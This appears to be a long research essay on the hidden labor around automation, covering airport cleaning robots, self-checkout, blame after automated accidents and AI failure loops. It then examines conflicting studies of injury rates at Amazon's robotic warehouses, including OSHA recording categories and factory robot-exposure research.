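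That comparison leaves out the effect of interruptions and assumes that the contractor counts the janitors' time. If the janitors work faster and still finish their rounds, the contractor pays nothing extra for the lost minutes, but it would have to pay a robot minder a salary.

Even the managers had little training. Antoni, the senior shift manager with the most training, circled five of the fourteen items on the airport's maintenance checklist because nobody had taught him how to do them. The technician usually came on Antoni's days off, so Antoni would leave an unused scrubber on top of a faulty robot and check later whether anyone had moved it.

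Northfield also updated the software remotely without telling the staff how the robots' routes might change. Antoni and another shift manager, Tegan, pointed out four places where they believed a robot had gone astray after an update. One robot had hit a concession stand and another had torn up the corners of some rubber mats. Nobody confirmed the cause. Even so, a message before each update would have taken Northfield very little effort and would have told the staff when to be on their guard, so the developer looks like the cheapest cost avoider for that part of the problem.

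Some of the ways workers kept robots running hid the fault. Staff sometimes emptied a robot's water tank and removed its scrubbers so that it could get around the airport without breaking down. The robot still shone ultraviolet light on the floor but no longer cleaned it.

Supermarket workers also did repairs. The self-checkout machines often broke down, and managers were reluctant to call a technician. Luis, a cashier in his fifties who had repaired equipment in the 1990s, unjammed the cash dispensers. This was not in his job description, and the store got some of a technician's skill from a cashier.

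Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) observes that technology designers tend to present patchwork as temporary, though the problems persist. Nearly two years into the airport's trial, janitors reported that the robots still broke down every day. The essay also applies the term to people who catch mistranslations in permit and benefit applications, whose knowledge is then used to improve the AI models. Their corrections help the developer as well as the employer.

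### Absorbing customers' anger

Self-checkout shifts scanning and bagging to customers, who aren't paid for it. Moradi et al. (2024) interviewed current and former cashiers and call this shift "pseudo-automation." When customers struggle with the machine, they turn to the nearest employee.

A Kroger subsidiary let shoppers scan goods in the aisles with a phone or a handheld device. When scanning failed, shoppers saw a message that help was on the way. But the location signal was imprecise and reached staff late, and by then many shoppers had lost patience and wandered off. An attendant can see a whole row of self-checkout machines at once, but with the handheld scanners employees had to search the store for a customer who was already annoyed.

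Managers' decisions could make customers angrier. Head offices set targets for the share of shoppers using self-checkout, and one store was working toward 30 percent. One cashier believed that managers understaffed the ordinary registers so that long lines would force people onto the machines, but a store manager said that self-checkout freed cashiers to help elsewhere in the store. Establishing which account was closer to the truth would require the stores' staffing records.

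Cashiers have always dealt with customers, so calming upset ones was part of the job. But cashiers said that managers expected both good service and speed, which left little time for it. One cashier, Lisa, felt that some customers saw her as an extension of the machine, even when she was working an ordinary register.

### Taking the blame

When a machine fails badly, people may blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system, at the expense of an operator who had only limited control over it.

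One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features were off because Uber's software was driving. After video showed Vasquez looking down, news coverage began to focus on her, and the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Elish questions whether the job was reasonable, since people are bad at suddenly taking control from a system that usually needs no help.

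Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. The National Transportation Safety Board found that her failure to monitor the road was the main cause, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Authorities say she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees, and that the company had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee.

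If the authorities are right, Vasquez neglected her main duty and deserves some of the blame. But an employer can also be at fault for designing a job that someone will eventually do badly, and only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

Technical standards can also affect who gets blamed. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and control passed to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours on highly automated aircraft. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by its own standard, so the failure could only be attributed to the pilots.

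Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a computerized radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Supermarkets generally accepted losses from theft at self-checkout as inevitable, although Mateescu and Elish had expected them to hold attendants liable. The airport janitors worried about liability if a robot hurt a passenger, but they described only near misses.

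Elish writes about public perceptions of fault, mostly after well-publicized accidents, so the argument is less informative about everyday discipline, such as when a slow pick caused by a database error goes on a worker's record.

### How employers counted the work

The tasks differed in whether anyone had assigned them, allowed time for them or paid for them.

| Task | In the job description? | Timed? | Paid? |
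| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing the surroundings | Farm owners took it on themselves | No set time, but only about one trial a year | Only through any gain in yield |
| Watching | Yes for self-checkout attendants, no for airport janitors | Attendants had to keep the line moving; janitors watched while doing their rounds | Usual wage |
| Rescuing | Partly for airport shift managers, no for the cashier who fixed cash dispensers | Janitors had to fit it around four rounds a shift | Usual wage |
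| Absorbing customers' anger | Yes, as customer service | Under pressure to serve quickly | Usual wage |
| Taking the blame | No | No | No, and it can lead to a conviction |

The usual wage covers time better than effort. A contractor that pays a janitor for the shift pays for the ten minutes spent mopping up after a robot, but nothing extra when the janitor then hurries to finish the round.

### Who can refuse

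Mateescu and Elish point out that farmers could decide against a new tool, while grocery workers had little or no say in the technology they used. Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* that this kind of powerlessness also makes the technology worse. Their paper, revised in January 2026, reviews research on AI in US social work, home healthcare and schoolteaching, which are low-status occupations where most workers are women.

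Ethnographers describe a loop in which developers and managers underestimate what workers know, and so leave them out of the tool's design and evaluate it against the wrong goals. The workers have to use the tool anyway. When it disappoints, others blame the workers, which reinforces the original low opinion of their skills.

The clearest example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps social workers decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. It scores each family from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the authorities will remove a child from the home within two years. But the law requires the workers to judge immediate risk. They had to use the tool and were not supposed to disagree with it "too often," so some limited how often they disagreed to protect their jobs. One worker said that staff who sent in feedback about a score were usually told why the score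 was right.

Doctors also got bad tools. Hospitals and universities spent decades and millions of dollars on software to support medical decisions, but doctors ignored it. Kawakami and colleagues argue that this gave developers a reason to find out what doctors needed. Like a compensating wage, the doctors' refusal made the people who chose the software bear some of the consequences of its faults. Judges can likewise disregard a risk score without fearing for their jobs.

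This is a plausible account of why some bad tools improve and others don't, but doctors differ from home health aides in many ways besides their power to refuse, including how much money goes into designing tools for them. Kawakami and colleagues also chose occupations they had already studied, and they don't measure whether AI fails more often in low-status work than in other work. Teachers also have some power to refuse. Some math teachers eventually abandoned a tutoring system because its self-paced lessons made it hard to keep a class together.

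In Amazon's warehouses, software can also make workers' refusal less effective. In *The Warehouse*, Delfanti describes sensors that track workers' movements and systems that re-route orders around sabotage, so a worker who holds up an item may not hold up the order. *Machinic dispossession and augmented despotism*, also by Delfanti, uses interviews with workers and managers to argue that the algorithms assigning and monitoring the work can be understood only together with the company's authoritarian management. A worker quoted in *Cog in the Machine* said that the workers *are* the machine, which goes beyond the familiar complaint about being part of it.

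*Coercion and Consent under Techno-Economic Despotism* draws on interviews at Amazon's oldest Polish warehouse and on workers' Facebook forums. Like Delfanti's research, it uses Marxist theory and concentrates on how the company controls people. Kang and Fox set out to show janitors' expertise. These different aims may partly explain why the Amazon workers come across as following orders and the janitors as skilled, though the jobs are also very different.

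### Workers who gained from the machine

Some workers benefited from the arrangement. Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University's hospitals that predicts which patients are at risk of sepsis, a leading cause of death in hospitals. Brown's *The hidden work created by artificial intelligence programs* reports that nurses had to work out how to pass the risk scores on to doctors and fit them into the emergency department's routines, which the developers hadn't thought about. The nurses had the freedom to improvise, and Elish said the program dramatically improved the care of patients with sepsis. Elish still considered the nurses' contribution undervalued.

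Staff at Pepper Parlour, a Japanese restaurant with robots, appreciated the machines and earned more, according to net.wars' *The railway and the balloon* (2026), which describes research by Elsa Concas, Stefan Larsson and Laetitia Tanqueray. The robots attracted customers, which gave the restaurant a gain it could share with its staff, while the airport's janitors had no comparable gain.

Northfield's technician believed working with the robots advanced the janitors' careers. That might have been true if the janitors had received more training. Scott, one of the first janitors to work with the robots, asked for formal training so he could deal with breakdowns himself. Four others wanted an app to send a robot to a coffee spill. They were willing to work with the machines but wanted more control over them. A colleague, Geoff, thought the airport should have hired two people instead of using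 robots.

The burden also varied between people using the same equipment. Matt, who was in his early twenties and worked on his uncle's farm in North Dakota, was happy to have a screen in the tractor, but his uncle found it mentally fatiguing.

### What fieldwork can and cannot establish

Ethnography is good at finding work that nobody has listed. Airport managers and administrators believed they had dealt with the janitors' fears about their jobs, but most of the janitors in the workshops were still worried. A study that interviewed only managers would have missed this, and might also have counted a robot as working when it had no scrubbers.

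A single site can also disprove a general claim. Northfield said that its robots fit into employees' routines and reduce their work. At the airport, the robots also added work, and the observations show how this happened, from the blocked route to the radio call to the unfinished round.

One site can't show how often this happens. The airport was a test site for early software, and only about ten of its 79 janitors remained at the start of the pandemic. The janitors said they had each taken on two or three extra tasks, partly because of the robots and partly because colleagues were missing. Their accounts don't allow us to tell how much each cause contributed. Other airports may have had quieter floors or better training.

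The workshops may also have encouraged complaints, because Kang and Fox started the discussion with comic strips of spills, breakdowns and urgent radio calls. The scenes came from their fieldwork, but people who see pictures of a robot failing are likely to talk about failures. The figure of ten extra minutes came from one janitor's grievance in a break room and was not measured.

Researchers can sometimes quantify such a grievance. Kang and Fox cite a study that measured the unpaid time Amazon Mechanical Turk workers spent looking for worthwhile tasks, messaging the people who post them and managing payments. Including that time reduced earlier estimates of the workers' earnings by nearly 25 percent on average. A similar study at an airport would have to include the time janitors spend looking for a robot, which someone designing the study from the job description wouldn't know to measure.

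## Injury records from robotized warehouses

US employers have to record injuries, but not how long a janitor spends looking for a robot. Researchers have used the injury records to compare Amazon warehouses with and without robots, and their main results seem to conflict. A team of economists found that severe injuries were much less common at the robotic sites, while a coalition of labor unions found that serious injuries were much more common there. The two groups define "severe" and "serious" differently, which explains some of the conflict but probably not most of it.

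### How the injury logs work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, has employers fill in three forms. Form 301 describes a single case, Form 300 lists a workplace's cases for the year, and Form 300A gives the annual totals. Warehouses with 20 or more employees must send OSHA their totals every year. In 2023 the agency also began collecting the details of individual cases, including their dates.

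An injury is recordable if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid or stops someone from doing their regular job. The employer puts each case in one of three categories:

- A lost-time injury keeps the worker away from work.
- A restricted-duty injury, which Amazon and its critics call "light duty," leaves the worker on easier or different work.
- Other recordable injuries need treatment, but the worker carries on with the usual job.

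These categories describe how an injury affected the person's work, so they don't match particular diagnoses. A strained back could fall into any of the three, depending partly on whether the employer has lighter work to offer.

Analysts compare workplaces of different sizes by the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers, calculated from hours worked. *Failure to Deliver*, a 2025 report by the union coalition Strategic Organizing Center, counts 39,062 recordable injuries at Amazon's US warehouses and delivery sites in 2024. Employees there worked the equivalent of 649,293 full-time jobs, so the rate was 6.0 injuries per 100 full-time workers.

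### Fewer severe injuries, more of the others

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) uses annual injury records from 141 Amazon fulfillment centers between 2016 and 2020 to examine how robots affect injuries. Robots might reduce injuries by taking over the dangerous tasks, or increase them by leaving people with fewer kinds of task to do at a faster pace.

In the study, robots were associated with 40 percent fewer severe injuries (those that made someone miss work) and 77 percent more non-severe injuries (recordable injuries without missed work).

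Suppose a warehouse without robots has 2 severe and 4 non-severe injuries a year per 100 workers. With robots, these percentages imply 1.2 severe and 7.08 non-severe injuries. The total rises 38 percent, from 6 to 8.28, even though severe injuries fall. A manager who counts only injuries that cause missed work would report that the robots had made the site much safer.

The result depends heavily on the starting mix of injuries, and the total rises only if that mix has more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Primed for Pain* (2021) reports 5.1 severe and 2.4 non-severe injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2017, which is close to that ratio. Applying the study's percentages to those figures would leave the total almost unchanged, at 7.3 instead of 7.5. With the 2019 figures, 5.1 and 3.9, the total would rise by about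 11 percent. The calculation is rough because these averages already include robotic sites, but it suggests that the increase in total injuries was smaller in most of the study's years than the invented example implies.

Amazon doesn't choose at random which buildings get robots. Robotic centers might also be newer, stock smaller goods or employ more new workers. These differences could partly explain an association between robots and injuries, so the study also looked at what happens when the same buildings get busier.

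### The peak-season test

If a faster pace causes the extra injuries, they should increase most when orders surge, as they do around Black Friday and Amazon's annual Prime Day sale. But people also work longer hours in those weeks, which could raise the number of injuries even if pace had no effect. The economists therefore used a triple-difference design, which compares peak periods with ordinary ones, robotic centers with older ones, and sprains and strains with injuries such as cuts, fractures and bruises, all at once.

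These invented weekly counts show how it works:

| Type of center and injury | Ordinary week | Peak week | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotic, sprains and strains | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Robotic, other injuries | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Non-robotic, sprains and strains | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Non-robotic, other injuries | 10 | 12 | 2 |

Strains rise by 4 a week more than other injuries at the robotic center, and by 1 a week more at the non-robotic center. The estimate is the difference, 3 strains a week. Longer hours would raise the counts in every row, so their effect would mostly cancel out. So would the effect of anything that makes strains more common at every warehouse in peak season, such as heavier parcels before Christmas.

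Strains rose disproportionately at robotic centers during the busiest periods. Burtch and colleagues conclude that the faster pace explains at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries. This is better evidence about pace than the annual comparison, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The same pattern would appear if Amazon sent more of its seasonal recruits to robotic centers and new recruits strained themselves more easily.

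According to counts published by the Strategic Organizing Center, Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day 2024, about a third more than the 770 of the week before. The highest weekly count that year was 1,043, in the week of the Cyber Monday sale. More people were injured in peak weeks, but Amazon's filings give hours worked only as annual totals, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the risk per hour rose.

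### What workers said about the pace

The researchers also analyzed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, an article about the study, quotes people at robotic centers who called the work "not physically exhausting" and preferred it to working at an older center. But they also described much higher targets, sometimes with pick rates two to three times those at non-robotic sites. Some felt burned out by the repetition, and others "zoned out."

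People who post about their jobs aren't a random sample, but these posts don't read like simple complaints, because the workers who reported higher targets also welcomed the end of long walks. Anway, a law student writing for the blog *OnLabor*, notes that workers in buildings without robots often walk 10 to 20 miles a day. Anway also cites a *New York Times* report that robots raised the average target from around 100 items an hour to between 300 and 400.

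Under such a target, Candace Dixon had to scan and stow an item every 11 seconds at a robotic station, climbing a stepladder for some and squatting to lift heavy ones. After two months and nearly 100,000 items, she had bulging discs and chronic pain that left her largely unable to work. Her doctor attributed the damage entirely to the job. Strains like hers can be serious, although George Mason University's article lists strains as non-severe and broken bones as severe.

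The higher pace can also raise injuries per worker while lowering injuries per item. In the first invented example, injuries per worker rose by 38 percent. If each worker also handled two and a half times as many items, injuries per item would fall by 45 percent. A company shipping a fixed number of items would then have fewer injuries in total because it would need fewer workers, but each remaining worker would face a higher risk. Under the earlier cost formula, the company could count this as a reduction in harm.

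### Two meanings of a serious injury

The Strategic Organizing Center compared Amazon's "sortable" fulfillment centers, which ship small and medium-sized items, with and without robots. In 2019, the centers with robots had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, about 54 percent more than the 5.1 at those without. The rate was higher at the robotic centers every year from 2017 to 2020. Engadget reported that the investigative outlet Reveal found a serious injury rate 50 percent higher at robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019.

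The coalition counts both lost-time and restricted-duty injuries as "serious," while the economists classify restricted-duty cases as non-severe.

| Category in the log | Burtch and colleagues | Strategic Organizing Center | In Amazon's lost-time rate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost-time | Severe | Serious | Yes |
| Restricted-duty | Non-severe | Serious | No |
| Other recordable | Non-severe | Recordable but not serious | No |

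Both findings can therefore be true of the same warehouse. Suppose that 3 of the 4 non-severe injuries in the invented example are restricted-duty cases. The coalition's serious rate would then rise 30 percent with robots, from 5 to 6.51, while the economists' severe rate fell 40 percent.

The actual figures are less consistent. In 2019, restricted-duty cases made up about 35 percent of serious injuries across Amazon's warehouses. If the non-robotic centers had that mix, and the economists' 77 percent increase applied equally to restricted-duty cases, adding robots would leave the serious injury rate at 5.1. The coalition found 7.9 at robotic sites. The economists' percentages would produce that rate only if about four-fifths of the serious injuries at non-robotic sites were restricted-duty cases. In 2017 the company-wide share was only about a fifth. With that share, the same percentages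 imply fewer serious injuries at robotic sites than at non-robotic ones, but the coalition again found more.

The definitions explain how robotized warehouses can have fewer severe injuries but more serious ones, but they don't explain a gap as large as 54 percent. The two analyses also cover different sets of buildings. The coalition's figure compares rates in a single year without adjustment, so it includes any effect of differences between the buildings other than robots. The economists' figures are average associations over five years, including 2020, when Amazon's pace and its handling of injuries both changed.

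Serious injury rates also vary widely among robotic warehouses, and the presence of robots alone can't explain those differences. Engadget reports a rate of 22 at a fulfillment center south of Seattle, almost three times the robotic average. Anway cites Reveal's finding that the rate at a warehouse in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. That comparison follows one building over time, but many other things can change at a warehouse in four years.

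### When injured workers stay at work

Between 2018 and 2020, Amazon introduced a "temporary light duty" policy that created positions for people too badly hurt to do their usual jobs. An injury that would once have sent someone home could now become a restricted-duty case. The rates below show the size of this shift. The Strategic Organizing Center calculated them per 100 full-time workers from Amazon's filings. Rates up to 2019 cover only warehouses, while later rates also include delivery sites, which made little difference to the 2020 rate.

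| Year | Lost-time | Restricted-duty | Other recordable | All recordable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| 2018 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| 2019 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

From 2018 to 2024 the lost-time rate fell by 78 percent, while the restricted-duty rate more than tripled. The total fell by about a quarter, much less than the lost-time rate did.

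The policy makes the economists' result harder to interpret. If every warehouse adopted it at the same time, comparing robotic and non-robotic sites would still be fair. But if robotic centers adopted it first, or found it easier to place injured people in other jobs, their severe injuries would fall and their non-severe injuries would rise without any change in how often people got hurt. In the invented example, this could account for the whole fall of 0.8 in severe cases but only about a quarter of the 3.08 extra non-severe ones. With Amazon's actual mix in 2017, it could account for nearly all of the change. The peak-season result is harder to explain this way, because it compares types of injury and doesn't depend on whether anyone missed work.

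Restricted duty can benefit injured workers, who may prefer lighter work to sitting at home on partial pay from workers' compensation. It also benefits the firm, which gets some work done and, as the coalition points out, may pay less for compensation insurance. But workers still bear the pain, and for longer than the term "non-severe" might suggest. In 2024 Amazon recorded about 1.69 million days of restricted duty and 29,070 restricted-duty cases, or 58 days per case. Some of those days belong to people who first missed work and then returned to lighter tasks, but the average across all serious injuries is still 46 days.

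In February 2021 the coalition surveyed 996 Amazon workers online. Of those who had been injured, 37 percent said managers had pressed them to return before they felt ready, and 74 percent had further pain or injury after going back. An online survey by a union group is likely to attract people with grievances, so these shares may be too high for Amazon's workforce as a whole.

### What changed after 2020

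The economists' data end in 2020, the year Amazon came closest to testing how the pace of work affects injuries. In March, as the pandemic began, the company suspended warnings and discipline for workers who missed productivity targets, but it kept using the robots. The recordable injury rate at its warehouses fell from 9.0 to 6.5, and the gap between robotic and non-robotic sites shrank to 14 percent. In October, Amazon reinstated the targets in revised form. The following year, serious injury rates were 7.3 at robotic warehouses and 5.7 at the others, a gap of 28 percent, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Shows Injury Rate at Amazon Warehouses is Up From 2020* (2022).

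The Strategic Organizing Center's *The Injury Machine* attributes the 2021 rise to the return of monitoring and production pressure. In a statement quoted in TechHQ's *Half of US warehouse injuries in 2021 was at Amazon*, Amazon blamed the number of new people it had to train and noted that the rate was still more than 13 percent below that of 2019. New workers probably do get hurt more often, but the timing doesn't fit Amazon's explanation very well. The full-time-equivalent workforce in its filings grew by roughly 70 percent in 2020, when the injury rate fell, and by only 16 percent in 2021, when the rate rose. However, net growth doesn't count recruits who replaced people who left, and some of the 2020 growth came from more sites sending in reports.

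The injury gap between robotic and non-robotic sites narrowed when Amazon eased its targets in 2020 and widened after they returned. This pattern is consistent with much of the harm coming from how Amazon ran the robots. When a worker picks or stows an item at a robotic station, a timer starts, and the system logs too long a delay as "time off task." Amazon could relax the consequences of these delays without changing the robots. However, the pandemic also changed what people bought, how close together they worked and who was willing to come in, so the 2020 data can't isolate the effect of the targets.

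Since the years the economists studied, Amazon has also added parcel-lifting arms and Proteus, a robot that moves heavy carts. Amazon says these machines reduce heavy lifting and repetitive motion, which would target the strains that the study found more of. The claim is plausible, but testing it requires comparing sites with and without the new machines. Neither the coalition's 2025 report nor Amazon's safety report separates robotic from non-robotic warehouses.

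Amazon's figures for 2025 show a further improvement:

| Amazon's rate | Change since 2019 | Change since 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recordable, worldwide | −43% | −14% |
| Lost-time, worldwide | −70% | −14% |
| Recordable, US warehousing | −39% | −16% |
| Lost-time, US warehousing | −79% | No change |
| Recordable, US courier and delivery | −59% | −19% |
| Lost-time, US courier and delivery | −81% | −28% |

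In US warehousing, the recordable rate fell in 2025 while the lost-time rate stayed flat, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The improvement must therefore have come from restricted-duty and other recordable injuries. Strains and sprains still make up more than half of Amazon's recordable injuries, though their rate has fallen 43 percent in six years. If these trends hold, the harm that the economists associated with robots may be declining as Amazon adds more of them. Better machines, better management or looser recording could explain the decline.

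In 2021 Amazon set out to halve its recordable rate by 2025, from 6.6 in 2020 to 3.3. Applying the latest percentages to the 2024 filings gives an estimated US rate of about 5 in 2025, which would mean Amazon achieved about half the reduction it promised.

Some of the recent decline may have little to do with Amazon. US private employers as a whole reported fewer injuries and illnesses in 2025 than in any year since 2003, according to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* reports that the 2025 decline was the third annual decline in a row.

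### Comparing Amazon with other warehouses

InternetUA reported in October 2026 that Amazon had called the Strategic Organizing Center's findings on robots, and a Senate committee report that raised a similar concern, flawed and based on outdated data. The complaint about outdated data is partly fair, because the coalition's comparisons of robotic and non-robotic sites stop in 2021. As of July 2026, the latest report the coalition listed was from 2025 and used data up to 2024.

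The coalition has a clear interest in the result. It describes its work as "campaigns that confront corporate power," and it ends its 2025 report by saying that organizing unions is Amazon workers' best path to safer jobs. But the numbers come from Amazon's own filings. CBS News' *Amazon's worker injury rates still higher than 2020* found that the coalition's rate for 2022 matched the rate Amazon had published for its warehouses. The economists, who have no such stake, reached a less damning conclusion from similar records. Burtch and colleagues had funding from the European Union's Erasmus+ program.

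Amazon and the coalition mostly disagree about what to compare those rates with, including which year to start from. Amazon measures from 2019, when its rate peaked at 9.0. The coalition measures from 2020, when the suspended targets had brought the rate down. By 2024 the warehouse rate was 6.2, which is 31 percent below the 2019 rate but only 5 percent below the 2020 rate. The coalition has a reason to start in 2020, the last full year before Amazon announced its goal, but doing so makes the progress look small.

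The comparison also depends on which injuries are counted. An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the company's recordable rate was about average for warehousing and its lost-time rate well below average. The coalition says that Amazon's serious injury rate is almost double that of other warehouses. The 2024 figures support both the lost-time claim and the coalition's claim. Amazon's warehouses had 1.0 lost-time injuries per 100 workers, against about 1.4 at other companies' warehouses, but 4.9 restricted-duty injuries against about 1.6. Other companies' jobs may be safer, or those companies may send injured workers home when Amazon would give them lighter work. Sending more workers home can't explain the whole difference, because Amazon's rate for all recordable injuries is also higher, at 6.2 against 3.7.

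Amazon's claim to be about average is weaker, because the average includes Amazon. The company employed 39 percent of US warehouse workers in 2024. Its March 2025 safety report compared it with warehouses of more than 1,000 employees, and Amazon employed 79 percent of the workers in that group. Even if the other large warehouses had had no injuries, Amazon's rate would have been only about 27 percent above the group's average.

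An average that excludes Amazon still depends on which industry codes companies report under. An Amazon representative told The Nation (2024) that competitors use different codes and that the injury categories are "subjective." In its 2021 filings, Amazon itself moved 393 facilities from the warehouse code to the courier code, though the coalition saw no change in the work there. Comparing Amazon with a single competitor avoids the average, but the two companies may still classify their sites differently. In 2020, Walmart's warehouses had 3.0 recordable injuries per 100 workers, less than half of Amazon's 6.5.

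Amazon's overall injury rate fell by 7.4 percent from 2023 to 2024, but rates rose at sites employing 38 percent of its US workers, which the coalition presents as a failure of management. Amazon has more than a thousand sites, so many of their rates would rise by chance even in a year of real improvement.

### Injuries that never reach the log

All of these comparisons depend on employers recording injuries properly. The main gap is injuries treated only with first aid, which under OSHA's rules includes ice, massage and ordinary doses of over-the-counter painkillers. If an on-site clinic treats a sore shoulder this way and the worker returns to the same station, the injury stays off the log. A clinic that is slow to send people to an outside doctor will therefore record fewer injuries while giving worse care.

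According to the coalition's summary of the Senate labor (HELP) committee's 2024 investigation, the committee accused Amazon of doing this and found that the company's internal injury rate was well above the one it reported. Michigan Public's *Amazon manipulated injury data to make warehouses appear safer* (2024) covers the same inquiry. An earlier letter from the committee mentioned a federal investigation into whether Amazon had misrepresented the extent of its injuries.

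The logs probably miss a larger share of strains than of fractures and other injuries that send people home, because a clinic can treat many strains with ice and painkillers for weeks, while a broken wrist needs a doctor. Since strains rose at robotic centers in peak season, under-recording may distort the comparison between robotic and non-robotic sites.

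## Labor-market studies and worker surveys

Amazon's injury logs cover only one company, but economists have studied robots across whole industries and countries, and other researchers have surveyed warehouse workers at many employers. These studies help show whether automation makes work safer, whether it makes work harder, and whether pay makes up for the burden on workers. Most of the safety research is on factories, so its results may not apply to warehouses.

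### Safer work in factories

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared US areas with more and less exposure to industrial robots between 2005 and 2011. The injury rates came from an OSHA program that collected records from about 80,000 employers a year, mostly in hazardous industries. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, or 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, reduced recordable injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, about 16 percent of the average rate of 7.1.

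Exposure rose by much less than that, from 1.34 to 1.71 robots per 1,000 workers, which implies 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers. Gihleb and colleagues estimate that this saved $1.67 billion a year, at $23,000 per injury. The estimate is probably too high, because it applies the effect to everyone who worked in 2011, but the effect came from manufacturing, which employs a small minority of Americans. The estimate also doesn't separate employers' savings from those of workers and their families.

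### How the studies isolate the effect of robots

Simply comparing places with many robots to places with few could be misleading, because a factory might buy robots in response to a high injury rate or a labor shortage that is already making its staff hurry. Researchers therefore look for changes in robot numbers that are unrelated to local working conditions.

They start from each area's mix of industries. Area c's exposure is a sum over all industries s:

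exposure of c = Σ (share of c's workers in s) × (robots per 1,000 workers in s nationally)

Suppose carmakers nationwide have 50 robots per 1,000 workers and other industries have none. A town with 10 percent of its workers in carmaking has an exposure of 5, and a town with 2 percent has an exposure of 1. This calculation doesn't require counting the robots in either town. Gihleb and colleagues used employment shares from 1990, before most of the robots arrived, so the shares can't reflect people changing jobs because of robots.

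National robot numbers may still respond to conditions in American workplaces. The study therefore used an instrumental variable, something that shifts the number of robots but has no other connection to the outcome. The instrument was robot adoption by the same industries in nine European countries. A European carmaker buys robots when they get better or cheaper, regardless of a labor shortage in Ohio.

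The calculation first predicts American exposure from the European figures, then measures how injuries change with predicted exposure. A one-unit rise in the European-based measure was associated with 0.495 fewer injuries per 100 workers and, the published figures imply, with about 0.42 standard deviations more exposure in the US. Dividing 0.495 by 0.42 gives the effect of about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers for each standard deviation of US exposure.

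The method fails if whatever drove European adoption also changed American workplaces in ways other than through robots. Competition from Chinese imports, for example, could have pushed manufacturers on both continents to automate while making their employees work harder. Gihleb and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for import competition. They also found no link between robot growth in 2005–2011 and changes in injury rates in 1996–2001, so the more exposed areas don't seem to have been getting safer before the robots arrived.

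### Why the factory results may not apply to warehouses

The reduction was in injuries that didn't keep people away from work, while the lost-time rate did not change significantly. Subtracting the published estimates shows that restricted-duty injuries fell by about 0.97 per 100 workers, nearly half their average rate, and other recordable injuries by about 0.33. Burtch and colleagues found the reverse at Amazon's robotic centers, where lost-time injuries were less common and the rest were more common. Lost-time rates are prone to reporting errors, according to research that Gihleb and colleagues cite, but that wouldn't explain why the less severe injuries moved in opposite directions in the two studies.

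Evidence from China also shows robots making industrial work safer. The stock of industrial robots there grew almost sixfold between 2013 and 2019. *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (VoxDev, 2025) reports that accidents and deaths fell more in cities whose industries had adopted more robots. In a separate household survey from 2009 to 2015, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced a worker's chance of injury by 2.25 percentage points. Older and less educated workers benefited most.

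Most of the improvement came from people working more safely in the same occupations. Robots could also have reduced accidents by putting people out of work, but this accounted for less than 2 percent of the effect. The researchers calculate that robots reduced accidents by 68.5 percent and deaths by 71 percent. These figures are hard to take literally, since the death rate fell by only 51 percent overall. Even if they mean the robots' share of the decline, they leave little of it to be explained by better enforcement or other kinds of safer equipment.

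The effect on service workers in China was not statistically significant. In the US study, the overall effect likewise came from manufacturing, where injuries fell by 1.75 per 100 workers, or 28 percent. The estimates for transportation and for retail and wholesale trade, the sectors closest to warehousing, were slightly above zero and not significant. The transportation estimate is compatible with anything from about 2 fewer injuries per 100 workers to 2.5 more.

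This result provides little evidence about whether robots affect injuries in warehouses, because Gihleb and colleagues measured exposure by area, and most of the robots were in factories. A warehouse near a robotized car plant therefore counted as exposed even if it had no robots of its own. The robot counts also leave out automated storage systems, and the injury data end in 2011, the year before Amazon bought Kiva.

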